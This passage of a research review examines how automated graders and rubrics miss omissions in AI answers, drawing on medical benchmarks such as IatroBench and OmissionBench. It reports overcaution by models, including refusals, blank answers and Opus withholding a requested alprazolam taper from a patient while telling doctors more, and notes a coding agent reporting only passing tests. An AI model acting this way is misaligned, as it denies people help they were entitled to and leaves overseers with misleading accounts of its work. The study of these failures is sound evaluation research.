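Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 of the answers using the primary grader's rubric. One agreed with the grader about as well as the two physicians agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.571 and 0.578), and the other agreed with it more closely (0.745). Both gave 0 to one of Opus's refusals in the alprazolam case. So the grader applied the rubric much as a physician would. But the physicians had to answer the same gating question, so their agreement is little evidence that the rubric measures harm well. A more capable grader using the same rubric would have the same problem.

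### Was the structured evaluation too severe?

The other possibility is that the omissions did little harm, so the primary grader was about right and the structured evaluation scored them too harshly. Some evidence for this comes from seven answers that both the physicians and the structured evaluation scored. The structured evaluation's average omission score was 1.43, while the physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00 and the primary grader 0.29. But seven answers are very few, and the physicians were using the rubric with the gate. Gringras had planned to compare the physicians directly with the structured evaluation and revise its instructions if agreement was poor, but never ran the comparison.

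Omission harm scores depend on the grading model as well as the rubric. When Opus used the primary grader's rubric on another sample, it scored omission harm 0.50 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash. Opus being a harsher grader may therefore account for roughly half of the 0.91-point difference between the structured evaluation and the primary grader, although the two figures come from different samples. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, also found that the number of omissions reported in medical answers depended on the grading model, though they used much smaller models.

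The structured evaluation was also inconsistent. It labelled 329 answers as having addressed every critical action, but it marked an action as missed in 98 of them and gave 164 an omission score of at least 1. It therefore assigned omission harm to at least 66 answers with no action marked as missed. Partial hits could explain some of these.

Opus was also grading its own answers, so it might have been lenient with itself, and it did give itself the lowest average omission harm of the six models. Gringras was more concerned that it would favour the clinical style of its answers to doctors, which would exaggerate the difference between patients and doctors. For Opus, that difference was 0.65 in the structured evaluation but only 0.06 with the primary grader. The primary grader's scores still showed an average difference of 0.27 across the other four models, mostly because of Llama 4. The tendency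 to tell patients less therefore doesn't depend entirely on self-grading, though the evidence that Opus is a strong example of it comes largely from Opus's own scores.

The 86.6% is best read as a measure of how much two graders with different rubrics disagree, not as the share of harmful omissions that graders miss. The claim that the gate is weak is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on which harm scores are right. Whether or not a patient should be given the schedule, this patient asked for it, and the primary grader gave the same score whether the answer contained it or not.

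### Refusals and empty answers can look safe

Suppose a chatbot responds to the bleach question with "I can't advise on household chemicals, so please ask a professional." The response contains no false or dangerous statement, so it scores 0 for commission harm. An answer that gives the right dilution and warns against mixing, but gets the contact time wrong, would score worse.

An empty answer can do well on a scale that measures only commission harm, the harm done by what an answer says. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average commission harm of the six models in IatroBench, at 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 3, but 86 of its 600 answers contained no text. In the paired scenarios, it gave blank answers to 73 of 220 questions from doctors and to none from patients. On a question about rationing insulin, nine of its ten answers to the doctor were blank and the other was excellent. Nearly all the blank answers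 had used up the test's limit on output length, so they may not have been refusals. Gringras didn't keep the records that would have shown the cause.

How researchers treat blank responses can change which model looks safest. Gringras's rubric gives blanks the maximum omission score of 4. With them included, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission harm in the structured evaluation, the second-worst result. Without them, it averaged 0.64, which would have been the best.

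Some tests exclude blank answers altogether. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score answers to 3,000 medical exam and research questions for seven kinds of harm. The graders do look for incomplete information, but the researchers excluded the 151 empty answers from every result. On one set of 1,000 exam questions, they classified 121 of the 902 remaining answers, or 13.4%, as critical. Counting all 98 blanks as critical too would have raised the figure to 21.9%. That would be harsh for exam questions, where no patient is waiting for a reply, but more reasonable for a service that people use in an emergency.

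Reporting blanks and refusals separately would avoid having to choose a harm score for them. But it wouldn't catch answers like Opus's to the alprazolam patient, which contained plenty of useful text but left out the thing requested.

### Does safety training cause omissions?

Gringras suggests that training and grading could reinforce each other. If developers penalise harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, training favours refusal. If they then test the model with graders that overlook omissions, the results look good and nobody corrects the problem. Omissions could accumulate with each round of training.

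The comparison is with defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests for fear of being sued for missing something. Gringras cites a survey of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in high-risk specialties, 93% of whom said they practised it.

The proposed loop is a hypothesis. IatroBench measured how models answered and how graders scored those answers, but not how training changed either. Before collecting the main data, Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger difference between their answers to doctors and to patients. The ranking relied on public information about the models' training. Across the five models, the rank correlation was 0.10, which doesn't support the prediction. But with only five models, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be statistically significant, so the test couldn't rule out a link.

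The overall scores don't fit a simple version of the hypothesis. Llama 4, which Gringras ranked as having the least safety training, had the highest omission harm in the structured evaluation (2.28), while Opus, ranked as having the most, had the lowest (0.79). Differences in general ability could account for this, and Opus scored its own responses.

A better test would train otherwise similar models with different penalties for omissions and then measure both kinds of harm. Developers know that refusals can do harm. Gringras notes that OpenAI has published a training approach meant to replace hard refusals with safe answers. If such methods work, they would weaken the loop at the training stage, even if graders still overlooked omissions.

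### When withholding is the right answer

Sometimes an answer should leave out what the user asked for. Six of IatroBench's scenarios test this. In one, a person asks for a specific insulin dose without giving the figure needed to calculate it. In another, someone wants help identifying a pill that might be counterfeit and contain fentanyl. A grader that rewarded every requested detail would push models towards dangerous guesses.

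But a justified refusal can still be incomplete. The person asking about insulin needs to know what information is missing and what to do in the meantime. Across these six scenarios, omission harm in the structured evaluation averaged 1.15, slightly above Gringras's target of 1. Llama 4 accounted for most of the excess. All ten of its answers with surviving records scored 3, and the structured evaluation classed nine of them as generic deflections.

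The alprazolam case is harder. Official US guidance recommends reducing the drug gradually under a plan tailored to the patient, and no guideline endorses the ten-day schedule in Gringras's reference answer, which presents it as an incomplete emergency measure. Giving the schedule also has a downside, since two of Opus's five answers to the psychiatrist received a commission score of 1. But a doctor can check a schedule against the patient's history and watch for problems, so there is a reasonable case for telling doctors more.

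Gringras replies that the patient may have no doctor to turn to, and would then have no advice except the model's. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the referral would work. Opus's answer gave the patient what they needed most if an emergency department would issue a short prescription, but if they had already tried that and failed, it would leave them with a list of warning signs and no way to avoid the danger. A rubric could include a criterion for whether the suggested help is available to this person, but the grader would need to know enough about the person's circumstances to apply it.

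Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the 2025 version of NOHARM. They measured restraint, meaning how well a model avoided recommendations of doubtful value, and completeness, meaning how often it included every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Models and combinations of models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other (correlation −0.69). o3 mini, an older OpenAI model, had the highest restraint of the individual models and the lowest completeness. Overall safety was best at intermediate restraint. Penalising omissions without penalising bad recommendations would probably push models below that level of restraint.

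### Safety omissions outside medicine

In a non-medical example, Asgari and colleagues measured how often graders fail to notice that a security report omits a problem. Because the researchers wrote the flawed reports themselves, their results don't show how often a model would leave a security problem out of a real report.

None of the studies discussed here measures that second rate outside medicine. The medical percentages can't be applied to other fields, because they depend on the cases, the lists of required content and the review standard.

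The methods may carry over better than the numbers. A coding agent's report on its own work resembles a scribe's note, because a log of what the agent did can serve as the transcript. If the log shows that three tests failed and the report mentions only the tests that passed, a reviewer can establish the omission without expertise in the project. The reviewer would still have to decide which failures mattered. A failure that the agent later fixed may not belong in a short report, but one that remains probably does.

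An automated test can reveal that code lacks a necessary check, even if a grader reading the code overlooks the omission, but only if someone thinks to write that test. For example, if a program lets any user delete any file, a test that tries to delete another user's file can expose the missing permission check.

Legal advice is closer to NOHARM. An answer about appealing an eviction might explain the grounds and forms correctly but leave out the deadline. The gap would not show in any transcript, and the client might not notice it until the deadline had passed. To measure how often this happens, lawyers would have to list what each answer needs, including deadlines that vary by place, and rate how much harm each omission could do.

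## How can a rubric or a grader be tested for omissions?

An omission can go undetected because the rubric lacks a criterion for it or because the grader is too lenient. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, so testers need to check separately whether the criteria cover everything that matters and whether the grader notices when something is missing. Graders that work without a rubric have to notice omissions that nobody has listed.

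### Planting an omission

To test a grader, researchers need outputs in which they know exactly what is missing. Fox and colleagues built OmissionBench for this purpose. It contains 500 pairs of medical notes, each with a flawed note and the same note without the flaw. In 298 pairs the flaw is a planted omission, and in the other 202 it is an added or altered fact.

The clean twins had to be complete, because otherwise a grader might flag a real omission in one and the test would count that as a false alarm. The audit of 98 notes described earlier had found that the clinicians' notes in public datasets were too inaccurate to use as they stood. In one of the two datasets, models graded 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies as critical. Some notes stated a guess as a certainty. For example, one recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

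The researchers therefore made their own clean notes and removed facts from those:

1. A language model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, and three other models check this fact sheet.
2. The researchers use the fact sheet to repair the clinician's note, which becomes the clean twin.
3. Two models from different developers grade how serious it would be to lose each fact.
4. An edit removes one fact from a copy of the note.
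5. A panel of models from different developers checks that the edit worked and that the note still reads naturally.

The fact sheets seem accurate. The researchers tested the extraction step on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of facts. Three of the 30 fact sheets failed the models' checks, and the other 27 contained 646 of the 650 listed facts. But 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check, and the researchers kept them and recorded the failures.

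The fact sheets were also longer than the human-written lists, so the researchers removed only facts they classed as core. Core facts alone averaged between 24.8 and 32.6 per sheet, depending on where the consultation came from, compared with 24.1 facts per human-written list.

Severity grades let researchers separate the results for a missing drug allergy from those for a missing detail about someone's job. The two models graded with the written severity rubric, and where they still disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade. A clinician outside the study later applied the same rubric to 12 findings from real AI-drafted notes, and gave nine the same grade and three a grade one step away.

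### Removing a fact completely is difficult

In the clean medical notes, 574 of 1,791 facts (32%) appeared in more than one place. Repetition was more common among the facts that the researchers thought an AI scribe might get wrong, where 51.6% of the critical ones were repeated.

The same thing can happen in the bleach answer. It might say "never mix bleach with other cleaners" under a safety heading and later explain that bleach and ammonia together produce a toxic gas. If a tester deletes only the safety heading and its text, part of the warning remains.

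Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact in 126 cases, and the panel accepted only 71 of the results. In most of the others, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An awkward gap would spoil the test, because a grader could notice the bad editing without noticing what was missing. In another 151 cases, the researchers left a trace on purpose, and the panel accepted 114. The researchers discarded all rejected notes instead of trying to fix them.

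They combined the new pairs with pairs from an earlier version of the benchmark and set aside five for technical reasons. Of the remaining 293 omission pairs, 150 contain no trace of the removed fact, 86 contain a fragment of it, and 57 contain a restated fact, meaning that the note still states it in full elsewhere.

It's debatable whether a grader should flag those 57 notes, because a doctor who reads the whole note will find the fact, but one who looks only at the allergy section may not. Reporting the three groups separately avoids having to settle this. The benchmark also includes 45 facts that the researchers removed in two ways, so testers can see how much a remaining trace matters for the same fact.

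All the pairs with added or altered facts come from the earlier version, while most omission pairs are new. A difference between a grader's results on the two kinds of pairs could therefore come partly from how the researchers built them. This doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the difference grew slightly when they used only the new omission pairs.

### Comparing a flawed output with its clean twin

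Paired discrimination measures how often a grader gives the flawed output a lower score than its clean twin. Ties count half:

paired discrimination = (share of pairs in which the flawed output scores lower) + ½ × (share of ties)

Suppose a grader scores the flawed note lower in 27% of pairs, gives both notes the same score in 63%, and scores the flawed note higher in 10%. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination is 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One of the graders that Fox and colleagues tested also scored 0.585 on omissions.

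Graders that behave very differently can get the same result. One that scored the flawed note lower in 17% of pairs and tied in the other 83% would also score 0.585. It would miss most omissions, but it would never score the flawed note higher. A grader that never tied and ordered 58.5% of pairs correctly would get the same score, but it would be wrong almost as often as it was right. It's therefore useful to report the shares of wins, ties and losses as well.

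Paired discrimination is also an upper limit on how well a grader can do in practice, because a real output doesn't come with a complete version to compare it with. Suppose a grader gives the bleach answer 7 without the warning and 8 with it. On a harder question about removing mould, it gives the flawed answer 4 and the complete one 5. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its paired discrimination is 1. But no cut-off separates the flawed answers from the complete ones, because any cut-off that flags the flawed answer scored 7 also flags the complete answer scored 5. The AUC, which compares every flawed answer with every complete one, is only 0.75.

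### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

A test that reflects real use gives the grader one output at a time and records whether the grader flags it. If testers report only the detection rate, a lower threshold for flagging outputs can look like an improvement in the grader.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of a grading prompt on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors, none of which are omissions. One version also told the grader to check that the text was complete. This instruction raised the detection rate from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set both versions to a false-alarm rate of 10%, the two prompts detected the same share of errors. The instruction had only made the grader more likely to report an error, whether or not the text contained one.

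How many false alarms are acceptable depends partly on how common omissions are. Suppose a grader has a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a test where half the outputs have an omission, 80% of its flags are correct. But if 150 out of 1,000 real outputs have one, the grader correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 85 of the other 850, so only 41% of its flags are correct. A person who has to check each flag may soon stop checking.

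Running a grader several times on the same notes can also make weak results look convincing if every run counts as new evidence. For two of the designs that Fox and colleagues ran three times, counting runs this way put the gap between detection and false alarms at 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors. With one majority verdict per note, the gap was between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

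### Testing a rubric and a grader together

Planted omissions can also test rubrics, as in the HealthBench experiment by Farrow and colleagues described earlier, where the model that planted the errors didn't see the criteria. In an earlier study they cite, a model had to plant an error that contradicted the rubric. That method can show whether a grader applies a criterion properly, but it can't reveal a missing criterion, because every planted error concerns something the rubric already covers.

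To check whether the omissions mattered, clinical reviewers rated nine of them twice each. In 17 of the 18 ratings, they said the omission could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

If the flawed answer and its twin get the same score, the rubric or the grader could be at fault. Changing one while keeping the other fixed can show which. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used three kinds of rubric and three graders to score 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. The table gives the paired discrimination of each combination.

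| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 12 general criteria for every question | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| Broad criteria written for each question | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| Criteria naming specific facts | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

Results with the 12 general criteria depended heavily on the grader's medical knowledge. When the criteria named specific facts, the weakest grader did nearly as well as the strongest. Writing criteria for each question didn't always help, since GPT-4.1 did worse with broad question-specific criteria than with the fixed list. The specific criteria had the advantage of being written by a model that could see the research behind the correct answers. These pairs also test false statements, so omissions might give a different pattern.

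Ties can indicate that a rubric is missing criteria. When the researchers deleted the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, the share of ties on the hardest questions rose from 3.6% to 39%. A lenient grader can also cause ties, so someone still needs to read the rubric. The rubric is at fault if no criterion mentions the planted fact, and the grader is at fault if it marked such a criterion as met.

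### Deleting sentences at random

Planting omissions as carefully as in OmissionBench takes a lot of work. A simpler test is to delete parts of an answer at random and see whether the score falls. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu run this test on answers from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They also damage answers by reversing the meaning of sentences and by adding irrelevant ones.

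Scores fell sharply when sentences were changed to mean the opposite, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score per share of sentences altered, reversing a tenth of the sentences would lower a HealthBench score by about 0.04. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to be changed to lower the score by a quarter. The abstract gives no result for deletion.

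Even a clear drop in score after random deletion would be only weak evidence that a rubric covers important omissions. Suppose the bleach answer has ten sentences and one is the mixing warning. Deleting a sentence at random removes the warning only a tenth of the time. If the rubric covers the other nine sentences but not the warning, the score will fall after most deletions, and the test will appear to succeed. The test can also make a good rubric appear to fail, because the score shouldn't fall when the deleted sentence was unnecessary or repeated something.

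A more useful version would delete each sentence in turn and list those whose removal leaves the score unchanged. An expert could then check that short list for anything important. But this can only find content missing from the rubric if the answer includes it. If the original answer left out the warning, the test couldn't show that the rubric leaves it out too.

### Comparing a rubric with an independent list

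A direct way to measure rubric coverage is to have experts write their own list of what a good answer needs, then count how many items on that list the rubric includes. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) does this for rubrics that language models write from a task and its source documents, without access to the experts' list. A criterion in the model's rubric covers an item on the list if both express the same requirement, even in different words.

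In that study, models first generate a large pool of criteria and then rank them to choose which to keep. As the full title states, the main limit is ranking, not generation. A criterion for the mixing warning might therefore be in the pool but not in the final rubric. Testing both the pool and the rubric would show whether the model failed to generate the criterion or generated it and then dropped it.

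*FinAutoRubric* (2026), which covers rubrics for financial research, defines coverage as the share of expert criteria that match at least one generated criterion. Each expert criterion counts equally, so a rubric that matched nine of the ten items on an expert's bleach list would have 90% coverage whether it missed the mixing warning or the rinsing step. If the warning were worth 4 points and the other items 1 point each, a rubric missing only the warning would have a weighted coverage of 9 out of 13, or 69%.

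*FinAutoRubric* also compares the scores that the two rubrics give to the same answers. Suppose three bleach answers all omit the warning. The experts' rubric might give them 60%, 50% and 40%, while a rubric with no criterion for the warning gives them 90%, 80% and 70%. Both rubrics rank the answers in the same order, but the second scores each one 30 points too high. Anyone who wants to know whether an answer is safe would need to look at the difference in scores.

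A rubric can also be tested without an expert list, by looking for weaknesses in an answer that meets all its criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion, and a reviewer lists what it still lacks. Another model then turns the valid gaps into new criteria, with instructions to ignore gaps that matter only to the approach the answer took. If a bleach rubric has no criterion for the warning about mixing, the answer might give only the dilution, contact time and gloves, and a good reviewer would notice that the warning is missing. But if the reviewer is also a language model, it might overlook the same omission, and the rubric would appear complete.

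### Automated checks of rubric quality

Some researchers have language models inspect the rubric. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts develop a list of common faults from 85 rubrics, then tested how well automated checks could find these faults in another 50. One fault is a missing criterion. In their example, a task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric grades only tone, grammar and spelling.

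The study measured the checks with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. For finding subjective wording, such as "clear" or "appropriate", the best reported F1 score was 0.86 in an early version of the study and 0.925 in the later version. For finding missing criteria, the best score was 0.706, from GPT-5.2 with a majority vote over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.483 with the same method.

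These figures are less impressive when compared with a baseline that flags every rubric. The experts found missing criteria in 47.4% of human-written rubrics and 36.7% of synthetic ones. If the test set had the same proportions, flagging every rubric would give an F1 of about 0.58 for missing criteria and 0.84 for subjective wording. The best check for missing criteria is therefore useful but far from reliable, and the often-quoted 0.86 for subjective wording is barely above the baseline.

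Qi and colleagues also tried measures that don't rely on a model to look for faults, such as how often graders agree when they use the rubric. On missing criteria, these measures scored between 0.567 and 0.585, about the same as flagging everything. This makes sense, because graders can agree perfectly on every criterion in a rubric that leaves out the most important one.

Models seem to agree much more when applying criteria than when judging the criteria themselves. In Dixit and Hosseini's study, the models that often disagreed about a rubric's faults agreed closely on whether answers met its criteria, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88. High agreement between graders therefore doesn't show that the rubric is complete.

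Aich and colleagues tested quality checks by damaging good rubrics, including by deleting criteria, much as OmissionBench deletes facts from notes. A simple classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric identified which of eight kinds of damage it had in 75% of cases, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. But each rubric had only one kind of damage, and real rubrics often have several. It may also be easier to notice that an expert's criterion has been deleted than to notice the absence of one that no expert thought of.

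### Estimating what nobody listed

All these comparisons depend on someone thinking of the missing item. Capture–recapture can estimate how many items nobody thought of. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose two experts separately list what a good answer should contain. Expert A lists 20 items, Expert B lists 24, and 16 items are on both lists. Expert B therefore found 16 of Expert A's 20 items, or 80%. If Expert B also found 80% of all the items that exist, there must be 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30. The general formula is:

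estimated total = (items on list A × items on list B) ÷ items on both lists

The two lists contain 20 + 24 − 16 = 28 different items, so about two are on neither list. The method can't identify those two items, so both could be minor or one could be the mixing warning.

The estimate depends on which items count as matches, which isn't always obvious. "Don't combine with ammonia" and "don't mix with other cleaners" could count as one item or two. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of matches.

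| Items on both lists | Estimated total | Different items listed | Estimated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 16 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 18 | 26.7 | 26 | 0.7 |

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an item more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because some items are more obvious than others. Suppose 14 of the 16 shared items are so obvious that any expert would list them. Of the less obvious items, Expert A found 6 and Expert B found 10, with 2 in common. The same formula then gives 6 × 10 ÷ 2 = 30 less obvious items, for a total of 44. The estimated number of items both experts missed rises from 2 to 16, although their lists haven't changed.

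Software engineers use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many faults an inspection missed. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use in software inspection to 1992. Two or more inspectors look for faults in the same document, and the estimate is based on how much their findings overlap. With two inspectors, it needs only the number of faults that each found alone and the number that both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains.

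Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, warn that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They propose a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. Two lists are therefore probably too few for a rubric as well. Two lists from similar language models would be even worse, because the models are likely to omit the same things.

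No published study appears to have used the two-list method on rubrics. The closest is *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies a related method, the Good–Turing estimate, to rubric items that models produce. This method estimates the chance that the next item will be new by dividing the number of items that have appeared exactly once by the total number drawn. If a model has produced 100 items, counting repeats, and 12 have appeared only once, that chance is about 12%.

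Matching was a problem there too. When the researchers grouped items by shared words under a strict rule, nearly every item counted as different, and the estimated chance of a new one stayed close to 100%. They treat such figures as upper limits because two wordings of the same requirement can count as two items. The estimate also covers only what the same models would produce if someone kept asking. A model that never generates the mixing warning could stop producing new items with that warning still missing.

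### Passing a test in one field doesn't guarantee good grading in another

Developers often edit a rubric and then run a validation benchmark to check that grading hasn't become worse. *When Rubrics Backfire* shows that this can miss serious problems. The paper describes edits that seemed to be natural improvements and maintained benchmark performance, but reduced graders' accuracy by up to 27.9% in the field where the developer wanted to use them. It calls this Rubric-Induced Preference Drift. Models trained on data produced with the affected graders picked up the same bias.

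The study measures which answers graders prefer, so it doesn't show how often an edit makes them overlook omissions. But an edit could plausibly have that effect. Suppose a developer changes "gives the safety warnings the user needs" to "gives the safety warnings the user needs, briefly". On a benchmark of simple household questions, where one warning is usually enough, the grader's choices might stay the same. On questions about pesticides, which can need several warnings, the grader might start to prefer answers that leave some out.

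A grader's threshold can also stop working within the same field. When Fox and colleagues moved from OmissionBench to 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, none of the thresholds they had set on the benchmark carried over. Developers who rely on a grader would benefit from testing it on their own outputs, with and without planted omissions, and repeating the test whenever they change the rubric or the grading model. If they also use those examples to improve the grader's instructions, they need to set others aside for testing. Fox and colleagues reserved 151 pairs from 47 consultations before they began tuning their prompts.

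## Do automated graders notice missing content?

Automated graders usually detect false statements in medical notes, but they often do little better than guessing at detecting missing facts. The clearest evidence comes from the main OmissionBench experiment, in which Fox and colleagues had one grading model check the same notes in eight different ways. How poorly graders detect omissions depends on the model, and they do much better when a criterion names the content to look for.

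### Eight versions of one grader

The eight designs combine three choices. The grader checks either faithfulness alone (the transcript supports everything in the note) or both faithfulness and completeness (the note also leaves out nothing important). It gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either ask it once, or ask it eight times and average the answers after limiting the influence of extreme ones.

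All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, because companies that check live products often can't afford more. Each design graded 293 notes with a planted omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and the 112 clean notes they were made from. Each design graded every note three times, which produced 14,568 judgements in total.

The two "paired" columns in the table give paired discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing. The last two columns show how often each design flagged a single note, using thresholds set in advance.

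| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Commissions, paired | Omissions, paired | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
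| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did far better on commissions (0.79 to 0.94) than on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). This is unsurprising for the four designs that checked only faithfulness, because removing a fact from a note doesn't make it unfaithful. The other four designs are a fairer test because they were instructed to check whether anything important was missing, but they still reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

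The best design, in the last row, did somewhat better on serious omissions, with a paired discrimination of 0.683 when the missing fact was critical and 0.568 when it was peripheral. Discrimination also depended on how much of the fact remained in the note. It was 0.690 when no trace was left, 0.607 when a fragment survived, and 0.526 when the note restated the fact elsewhere. Discrimination would still be low without the notes that restated the fact, since even complete removals reached only 0.690.

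### What the graders did with a single note

When each note was graded alone, without a clean version for comparison, the yes/no completeness check with eight votes had the highest detection rate. It flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission but also 32.1% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The designs that gave scores raised far fewer false alarms, but they missed nearly every omission. One of them, which checked completeness and gave a single score, often detected added or altered facts but was no more likely to flag a note with an omission than a clean note. With the same prompt and threshold, it flagged 58.7% of the notes with an added or altered fact, 4.7% of the notes with an omission, and 5.7% of the clean notes.

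Switching from yes/no answers to scores mostly raises the threshold for flagging a note. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The yes/no design with eight votes would flag about 63 notes with omissions and 273 without, so 19% of its flags would be correct. The equivalent design with scores would flag about 12 notes with omissions and 55 without, so 18% would be correct. Random flagging would be correct 15% of the time. Switching to scores would therefore leave only a fifth as many flags to check, but those flags would be no more likely to be correct.

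Choosing a better threshold wouldn't solve this, because the AUC for omissions was only 0.503 to 0.575 across the eight designs. Fox and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 10% as the limit for a usable grader. No scored design caught more than 8.3% of the notes with an omission at any threshold within that limit.

### Remedies that did not fix it

The three choices in the table are the fixes most developers would try first. Each helped a little when the grader could compare a note with a complete version of it, but none made the grader usable on notes graded alone.

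- Asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052 on average. It also made the grader flag more of everything. In the yes/no design with one vote, detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3% and false alarms rose from 8.9% to 31.8%.
- Asking for a score instead of a verdict raised paired discrimination by 0.053 on average, while detection and false alarms both fell.
- Asking eight times instead of once raised it by 0.036 on average.

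In the scored design that checked completeness, eight votes raised paired discrimination by only 0.049, counting ties as half. The share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower rose from 27% to 43%, but that increase exaggerates the effect of voting. Much of it came from breaking ties, which fell from 63% to 41%, and the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored higher also rose, from 10% to 16%.

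The researchers' company used a faithfulness grader in its product, with a prompt stating that omissions are not errors. When the researchers deleted that statement, detection of omissions fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The grader falsely flagged 12.1% of clean notes with all three wordings, so this was a real improvement rather than a threshold shift. The change is small and worth making in similar prompts, but the reworded grader still missed about three-quarters of the omissions.

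More elaborate prompts had similar limits. The researchers' best handwritten prompt, which included eight worked examples, all about omissions, caught 8.4% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. G-Eval, a widely used method that scores several general qualities separately, had a paired discrimination of 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on commissions. Splitting the judgement into qualities such as completeness still requires the grader to answer an open question about the whole note.

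For the last remedy, Fox and colleagues let software write the prompt. They used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads examples of a prompt's mistakes, rewrites the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. In the main search, GEPA learned from 45 consultations and used another 20 to decide which versions to keep. The researchers then tested the winning prompts on 47 consultations that the search had not used.

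None of the gains carried over to the new consultations. For the best of the eight designs, the winning prompt improved paired discrimination there by 0.004, far less than the normal variation between runs. For a separate grader that checks facts one at a time, the winning prompt beat the original by 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations but did 2.3 points worse on the 47.

The gain on the 20 consultations was never convincing, since it came from eight wins and three losses. Similarly, the winner of an earlier search wrongly flagged 2 of 22 clean notes (9.1%) during development, but 21.9% in the full test. Anyone who tunes a grading prompt on a few dozen examples could easily adopt a change that has no effect.

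These results don't rule out better prompts. Every search ran with the grader's reasoning switched off, and the winning prompt from the earlier search performed considerably better when the researchers later let the model reason.

### A different model did better

Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompts to see whether the problem was specific to one model. Paired discrimination was still higher on commissions (0.951 and 0.961) than on omissions (0.551 and 0.683).

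But Gemini was much better on single notes. The table compares the two models at the same threshold, using the design that checks completeness and gives one score.

| | GPT-family model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a commission flagged | 58.7% | 90.9% |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 4.7% | 19.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Gemini still missed four out of five omissions, but its flags were informative. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, about 63% of its flags would be correct. Its detection rate was also stable, at between 19.1% and 20.5% in three separate runs.

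A stricter threshold did better still. When the researchers flagged every note that scored below 10, Gemini caught 44.9% of the omissions with 9.6% false alarms, which is within their limit for a usable grader. They are cautious about this figure because the threshold works only if the model gives clean notes exactly 10, and they had tested that on just one set of notes. This caution seems right. But the result means the claim that ordinary graders can't find omissions in single notes applies to one model with its reasoning off, and not to graders in general. The claim that graders are better at finding commissions is better supported.

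It isn't clear whether Gemini did better because of the model itself or because it could reason a little. Google's service doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, while the GPT-family model could not reason at all. Neither the model nor the reasoning helped with restated facts, where Gemini's paired discrimination was 0.509.

The best of the eight original designs also seemed to do better on real notes from commercial AI scribes. It flagged 29.9% of 87 notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of 174 notes in which the earlier audit had found nothing wrong. However, those 87 notes contained 284 verified errors of all kinds, an average of more than three per note. The grader returned only a score, so it may have marked some notes down for a wrong statement rather than the omission.

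### Is the comparison fair?

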